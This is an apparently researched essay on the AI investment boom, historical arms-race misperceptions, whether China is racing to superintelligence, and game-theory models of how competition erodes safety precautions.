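| Liberty Street Economics | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | about $300 billion | – |
| Furman | All data centres and their equipment in the US | – | about $840 billion a year |

Furman's figure, about 2.5% of US GDP, is the best one to compare with the railways or with Apollo's peak of 0.4%. Some of this spending would have happened without an AI boom. Furman puts the amount above the 2015–2022 trend at 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

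These totals exclude Chinese companies. Alibaba made the largest pledge by a Chinese company in early 2025, promising to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

Forecasts for 2027 are less definite. Fitzgerald found that by late October 2026 companies had given only early, qualitative guidance. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the data centres planned for the United States would require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Since spending in the first two years was well below that average, it would have to run at about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027. He expects the build-out to be larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railway or telecoms booms. But his figure is the cost of completing all the planned projects, and some may never be built, as happened with the railways.

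Until recently, the largest companies could pay for all this from their profits. In 2026 the capital spending of the five companies Van Nieuwerburgh examines is likely to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so they are turning to leases, joint ventures and loans from private funds. One of his main examples is Hyperion, a Meta campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build it for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. Meta rents the campus on leases that initially last four years, and has promised to compensate the investors if it leaves early and the campus has lost too much value. Meta therefore shows less debt in its accounts but keeps much of the risk.

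Some of the money also returns to investors as revenue. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, the two companies could lose a customer and part of their investment at the same time.

The build-out has so far had little effect on American output. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that it has raised GDP by about 0.3%, although the extra spending amounts to 1.3% of GDP. Imports explain most of the gap, since he assumes that three-quarters of the money is spent on foreign goods, mainly computers. His estimate rises to 0.6% when he includes the stock-market boom, which has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI, which he considers "debatable and not large".

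### How much of the money is for superintelligence

Customer demand explains much of the investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise in data-centre investment to current and expected demand for AI services. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was 48% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Microsoft cut its forecast for capital spending in October because suppliers were delivering capacity late, not because it lacked customers.

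However, Carollo and colleagues also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the biggest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. The companies must therefore be counting on much larger sales, but AI could generate those sales by being useful to every office while still falling far short of superintelligence.

Executives' statements are some evidence that companies are also motivated by a prize only one of them can win. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk. Someone competing for such a prize would reason this way. But saying so also helps to recruit researchers and impress investors, so how companies use their computing power is better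 evidence of their motives.

A company building for ordinary demand would sign up customers first and use most of its chips to serve them. One racing for superintelligence would use more of its chips for research and keep building even if its sales forecasts fell. Judging by how it uses its chips, OpenAI looks like it is racing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and development rather than serving users. But this could also fit a company building for ordinary demand, since drug companies spend heavily on research before they have anything to sell. OpenAI's response to a fall in its sales forecasts would be a better test, but they have not fallen yet.

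The distinction matters more to investors than to the race. Within days, a company can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model. Even a data centre built only to sell cloud services adds to the computing power available for an attempt at superintelligence.

### Whether money buys progress

Companies can make AI more capable by improving algorithms as well as by buying more chips. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations,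 including some that were the most capable available. Outsiders have usually overestimated how many calculations the company used.

That is a small amount compared with the build-out. The national project Berg and Ho imagined could do a training run about 2,000 times as large.

Yet Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms, because they have to test many ideas, most of which fail. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to algorithms and lists computing power for experiments as one of the things that produce them. Some algorithms also show their full advantage only in large models, so a company with few chips might overlook them.

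So money does buy progress, but much of that progress comes through experiments, whose results are harder to keep from rivals than a data centre is. Rivals can hire the people who ran the experiments, or read about their methods once someone publishes them. The biggest spender may therefore pay for discoveries that everyone uses. Kaplan is describing his own company, however, and his account may apply less well to developers with more chips and fewer good ideas.

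### Why sunk investment makes limits harder

A company has much more to lose from a limit on AI after it has built a data centre than before. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion. Suppose the owner expects to earn $45 billion from it after running costs. A ban before construction would cost the owner $4 billion in lost profit. After construction, the same ban would cost $45 billion, because the owner could not recover the $41 billion already spent. The owner could then justify spending up to eleven times as much to stop the ban.

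In 1844, for example, William Gladstone, the minister responsible for Britain's railways, proposed a law that would have let the state revise fares and eventually buy new lines. The railway companies, which had many allies in Parliament, objected strongly, and Gladstone weakened the bill. It still let the state buy lines, but the state never used that power.

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in October that the AI companies Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had already committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, with some contracts running for decades. Lenders, landlords and power companies now depend on those payments. Many savers also have a stake, since by Furman's count seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A government that halted AI development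 would have to deal with all these groups.

Investors have also begun to spend directly on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. But not all companies with large investments want light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. An established company might profit from some limits, because a cap on new data centres would make its existing ones more valuable.

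### If the funding stopped

Investors are already nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value after its results in October 2026, InternetUA reported. The BIS has warned that competition leaves "all firms vulnerable to disappointments in AI payoffs", according to Fortune (2026). *The AI investment race* finds that larger booms end in deeper busts, partly because struggling companies would all try to sell the same specialised equipment. It also finds that one company's failure could spread through AI companies' investments in each other.

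The wider economy might cope if the AI build-out and stock boom both ended. In Furman's simulation, this would cut American growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is not close to a recession. But the simulation uses the Fed's model, in which a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, and a wave of defaults on data-centre loans could do more damage than that.

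A crash would slow the race but might not end it. Suppose three of the five firms in the contest model went bankrupt while the prize stayed at $1 trillion. Total spending would fall from $800 billion to $500 billion, but each survivor would spend $250 billion instead of $160 billion. If investors also decided the prize was worth half as much, each survivor would spend $125 billion. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would be most likely to survive because they have other profits to draw on, while developers like OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside money.

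Construction might also continue for some time after a crash in AI funding. British railway building peaked two years after railway shares did, because companies had signed contracts and could still demand money from their shareholders. The surviving AI companies could buy chips and half-finished data centres cheaply, as buyers did with Global Crossing's cables. A government could buy them too, and a state project that looked too expensive during the boom might then look affordable.

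## How rivals misjudge each other and race anyway

Companies can read their competitors' accounts, but governments competing over a weapon hide most of their work on it, so each has to guess how far the other has got. Wrong guesses contributed to two of the largest American weapons programmes of the twentieth century.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, and may end up no safer than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this security dilemma in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so each has to look after its own safety. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis added that the problem remains even if a state is certain its rival means no harm today, because neither state can guarantee that it will stay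 peaceful.

One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built a line, Britain would be much worse off. If both built one, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The author therefore recommended building. Jervis points out that the author never considered that neither side might build, which would have cost nothing.

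States are more likely to hold back when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting the other side. They are also more likely to do so when competition would badly hurt both sides and each expects the other to show restraint. With superintelligence, the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage pushes states to race, even though the fear of losing control gives all of them a reason to hold back.

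Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when preparations for the two look alike. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four possible situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: states have to assume the worst and act early | States still alarm each other, but can be safe without matching every move |
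| Preparations look different | Aggression can pay, but peaceful states get some warning | Safest: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone |

If attack is easier than defence, a small lead can be decisive and waiting is risky. Beliefs about which is easier matter as much as the facts. European generals before 1914 planned for quick offensives, and learned only during the war how strongly machine guns and trenches favoured the defender. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, however, presents a model in which states do best when defence is much easier, but worst somewhere in the middle rather than when attack is easiest.

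Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could help design biological weapons, find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a working missile defence. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. But a government that believed its deterrent was vulnerable, even if it was wrong, might be quicker to fire in a crisis.

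The second condition fits AI better. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is working on by looking at the building. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and both expect to win a war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fake an advance in AI fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist.

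### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, stayed in Germany when the war began. Many physicists who had fled Europe thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

In June 1942 German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, judged that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and materials for other weapons. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) dates the German decision against a crash programme to that month, while the museum's *The Race for the Bomb* puts it later, by the end of 1942. German research continued, but never on an industrial scale. Roosevelt gave the American project its final approval in December 1942, at about the time Germany, its main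 competitor, dropped out.

British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get an atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) finds that they made no great effort to alert their colleagues building the American bomb, who did not believe what they heard. General Groves sent his own investigators, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon.

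Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying that when he learned the Germans had given up on a bomb "a long time before", he decided his presence "was no longer justified". He left before Christmas 1944 and, by Belfield's account, was the only scientist to resign for that reason. According to CERN Courier, the laboratory was racing to assemble the bombs, and few people there questioned whether to continue, although they knew that Japan could not build one either.

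Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. He also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. By then the project had factories, a huge workforce and several other justifications, so it could continue without the original one.

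The Germans also misjudged the race. After the war the British held ten German physicists at a country house and secretly recorded them. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how the news of Hiroshima astounded the physicists. They had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, so they had little reason to hurry.

Belfield accepts that the Allied scientists were arguably right to start, since they could not know what Germany would decide and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. The Allies are harder to defend for making so little effort to find out what Germany had decided, and for letting the answer have so little effect on their own work.

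### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959.

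Satellite photographs ended the scare in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, later wrote that the new intelligence estimate showed four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. By either count, the earlier forecasts were at least ten times too high.

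The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In fact he had decided not to build many of the first, clumsy model. That decision mattered more to Ellsberg than the number of missiles, because the Soviet Union had passed up its only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. This made him doubt that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest.

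The Air Force gained from the error, since high forecasts helped justify its missiles. Army and Navy analysts had dissented, but officials sidelined them. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the missile gap in the 1960 election, though it is unclear how much he believed in it. The story survived because secrecy kept the people who could have disproved it from speaking out.

The missile programme continued after its original justification had gone, as the Manhattan Project had, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belfield thinks the missile-gap scare may have brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years, but that is probably too much, since Eisenhower had already made them a top priority in 1955. The scare may have had a more serious effect on the Soviet Union. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced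 publicly how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the actual missile gap, which favoured the United States.

### Real and underestimated rivals

Sometimes the rival really is racing. Germany's navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, began building a battle fleet in 1898 to make Germany a world power equal to Britain. *The Security Dilemma and the Causes of World War I*, a student essay in Fresh Writing, argues that Britain already had the strongest navy and built more ships only to keep its position. But the fleet that protected Britain's food imports could also blockade Germany, so German leaders had reason to see it as a threat.

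In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own, which left Germany with far less catching up to do. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might be building faster than it admitted and could have 17 ships of the new type by the spring of 1912. Parliament ended up paying for eight new ships instead of four. Germany had only nine by the spring of 1912. British leaders had been right about what Germany was trying to do but had overestimated how fast it was building. When war came in 1914, Britain led by about 29 to 17.

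Governments can also underestimate a rival. American intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders agreed that the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. The historian Vincent Houghton notes that American intelligence had judged the German programme correctly five years earlier.

A state may not even realise that its rival has stopped. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed it continued in secret. Partly for that reason, they built the largest such programme in history, which violated a treaty they had signed in 1972.

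Belfield uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against assuming that the United States is in a race over AI. One reader objected that both cases support his view, while he mentioned underestimated rivals only briefly and without changing his conclusions. Belfield conceded that his essay could not show whether overestimating or underestimating rivals is more common, but he had meant it as a cautionary tale to prompt people to check their assumptions. Another reader thought the essay relied on hindsight, arguing that when a rival's intentions are very uncertain, a government has to consider how bad each possible mistake would be, and scepticism is not automatically the safer choice.

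These criticisms are fair. Nobody seems to have counted how many suspected races were real, so we can't use history to estimate how likely it is that China is racing today. But past cases do suggest that governments should check carefully whether a rival is racing before they start, and check again later. The Alsos mission and the satellites cost very little compared with the programmes whose assumptions they overturned.

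### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People use the phrase "AI race" for several different contests, including building superintelligence first, selling AI to the rest of the world, and putting it to use domestically. The United States and China are clearly competing over sales and use, but people disagree about whether they are racing to build superintelligence.

American officials are sure that they are in some kind of AI race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and claimed that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). President Biden's advisers told reporters that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

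The Biden and Trump administrations had different races in mind. Biden's advisers feared that China might reach AGI first. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country racing China to superintelligence.

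The clearest Chinese statement of intent comes from a company, Alibaba. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap with superintelligence as its final goal, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own, and eventually improves itself. He also said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had already pledged. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers, have said they want to build AGI.

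Chinese developers are also good enough to compete. In late 2026 their best models were some months behind the best that American companies had released, though those companies had stronger unreleased models. The small gap doesn't show that China is trying to come first, because a developer can stay a few months behind by studying what the leaders do, which costs much less than leading.

The main argument against the idea that China is racing to superintelligence comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He writes that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length.

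Chinese policy is good evidence for his view. The AI+ Initiative, the August 2025 plan that set the government's targets for adoption, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore" paths to developing it. China's top economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it.

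Transformer reports that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

These sources are not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, Transformer's article is by his co-author on a longer paper, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. All of them also depend mainly on public documents, which would not reveal a secret programme. Some observers reject the conclusion. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

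American companies are racing each other, and at least one large Chinese company says it has the same goal, but nobody has produced good public evidence that the Chinese government has joined the race.

### How companies use the race argument

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AI companies have invoked China this way for years. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

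The argument is most useful against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. A group funded by Meta has used a similar argument against state AI laws. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

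Companies also use the arms-race story to win contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

People use fear of China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites the Chinese threat as a reason to tighten export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them. The fear alone is therefore not enough to determine which policy would make the United States safer.

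The threat may still be real. The Air Force stood to gain from warnings about Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union did build a large force of them later in the 1960s. Some people in the AI industry surely believe what they say. But companies that profit from a threat should not be the main source of information about it. In AI they often are, because they know more than the government about their rivals' progress.

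### What would show that China is racing

Belfield suggests watching a rival's researchers, computing power and government spending. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. If China's best AI researchers stopped publishing and its companies stopped releasing their most capable models, that would be a similar warning. Many Chinese developers still let anyone download their models, which would be strange if the government expected one model to decide the balance of power. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which is a sign of caution.

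The allocation of chips would be stronger evidence. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a serious state attempt at superintelligence would probably have to take them from many companies and give them to one developer. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this. Such a move would be hard to hide, because businesses across China would lose computing power they use every day. Satellites could also spot a very large new data centre, though not what runs inside it.

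Spending is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry, but that money could pay for factory robots as easily as for superintelligence. A large budget for a single laboratory with orders to build AGI would be much stronger evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence. So would reliable intelligence that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence soon and think that coming second would be a disaster.

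A lack of visible signs of a race should reassure other governments only if they would probably have seen such signs. A giant state project that pooled chips would be hard to miss, so seeing no sign of one is fairly good evidence that it doesn't exist. But Alibaba or another large company could be racing with much less visible evidence, because it could quietly change how it used its own chips.

### Whether believing in a race creates one

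Suppose American officials believe that China is racing when it is not. They speed up their own work and restrict China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders see a rival trying to hold them back, so they put more money into domestic chips and guard their research more closely. American officials then take the spending and secrecy as proof that they were right.

Parts of this have already happened. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces how American worries about the misuse of advanced AI turned in 2021 and 2022 into a fear that China would reach AGI first, which led to the export controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, potentially over Taiwan.

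The belief may also weaken people in China who want restraint. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is a single anecdote, but the same thing happens in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, critics accused him of helping Chinese propaganda.

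American beliefs created only part of the rivalry. In 2017, five years before the main export controls, China announced that it meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and it had wanted to make its own advanced chips even before that. There is fairly good evidence that talk of a race has made both sides more suspicious, but much less that it has made China try to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that such talk still could.

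If it turned out that China was not racing, American companies would still race each other, because each would fear losing to the others. But they would no longer have their best argument against letting the government slow them all down at once.

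## How racing wears down precautions

A developer afraid of losing a race can save time by skipping tests, releasing a system before anyone understands it well, or moving researchers from safety to capabilities. Its rivals then have reason to do the same. They may all end up in the same positions in the race as before, but with fewer precautions. Several groups of researchers have built formal models of this process, which help show when it happens and what might stop it.

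### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

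A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would also be roughly its payoff. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. It has no reason to overtake as long as

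*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.05, but it would expect to gain no more than by letting the leader win, which gives it a payoff of 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would let the leader raise its safety to 0.5. The danger is therefore greatest when the lead is small and enmity is high.

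Information can also make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and chance gives each a capability anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety, because cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about five percentage points, which doesn't quite make up for the added risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a one-in-three chance of disaster. If each knows both capabilities, the chance is five in twelve, because in three-quarters of races the lead is too small for the leading team to choose complete safety.

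In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but openness can be safer than partial secrecy. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when teams know no one's capabilities, 78% when they know only their own, and 67% when they know everyone's. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's summary that the danger grows the more teams know. AI companies today are closer to openness, since they publish test scores for their new models.

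### Whether two countries can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a simpler choice between two countries. Each develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by doing less to reduce risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

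As an invented example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, yet both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, neither country gains by changing pace alone, whether both are at baseline or both are accelerating. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 here.

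If a country's rival accelerates, the country should accelerate too, however large *c* is, because it will suffer the harm anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory on this point. In a race already under way, a catastrophe hurts each side equally whoever causes it, so its size does not affect the decision to deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race.

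This is probably too pessimistic. Tan assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. Both models also assume that a second racer adds no danger once the first has started, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, pressure from the follower makes the leader cut its precautions, so a follower that eased off would make itself safer too.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose those returns are the same at either speed, *c* is 10, and each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other ever does. Holding back is then worth 60. A country that accelerates first gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it doesn't, because its rival then accelerates too. It therefore gains by accelerating only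 if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5%.

A round is, in effect, the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. It is easier to maintain if countries can detect cheating quickly and if careful development earns more than hasty development in the meantime.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND analyst, starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game and adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential risk that accumulates over time.

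### How much speed costs in safety

The contest model of private investment explained why companies overspend but left out the danger they create. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a prize, any of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning, while its competitors bear much of the extra danger.

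Gan follows the companies from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits how much computing power each company uses to make AI more capable, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the model so that the companies would race at that speed. The 4% depends heavily on another assumption, that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, a slower pace could add danger, because people would live with risky systems for longer.

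There are good reasons to think that more time helps researchers make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Testing is also much less useful in a race, because a company that is afraid of falling behind may release a model even if it fails the tests.

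In Gan's model, more safety work doesn't fully make up for speed. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much by going faster. One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that slows every company, because its competitors only partly follow.

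The companies would also slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous, because a company that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners, and having its competitor's methods would remove that reason. In practice, companies publish late and withhold a good deal, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

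### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

A common objection to a moratorium on superintelligence is that any state would be foolish to observe it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a game in which two states either race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Four other quantities matter:

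- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, compares a catastrophe with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how much a lead or a sprint affects who wins.

Take two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but in 15% of those cases it causes a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6, so if both states think *C* is that high, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause.

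Pausing while the other state races is harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the racing state will probably win. A state should pause alone only if *C* is above about 8.9.

With these numbers, the model has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
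| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | Equal states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | For example, a lead of 0.2 and *C* of 2 |

In the subversion case, the leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the follower's best hope is to take risks. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger in nuclear strategy, where a weaker state that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its weapons.

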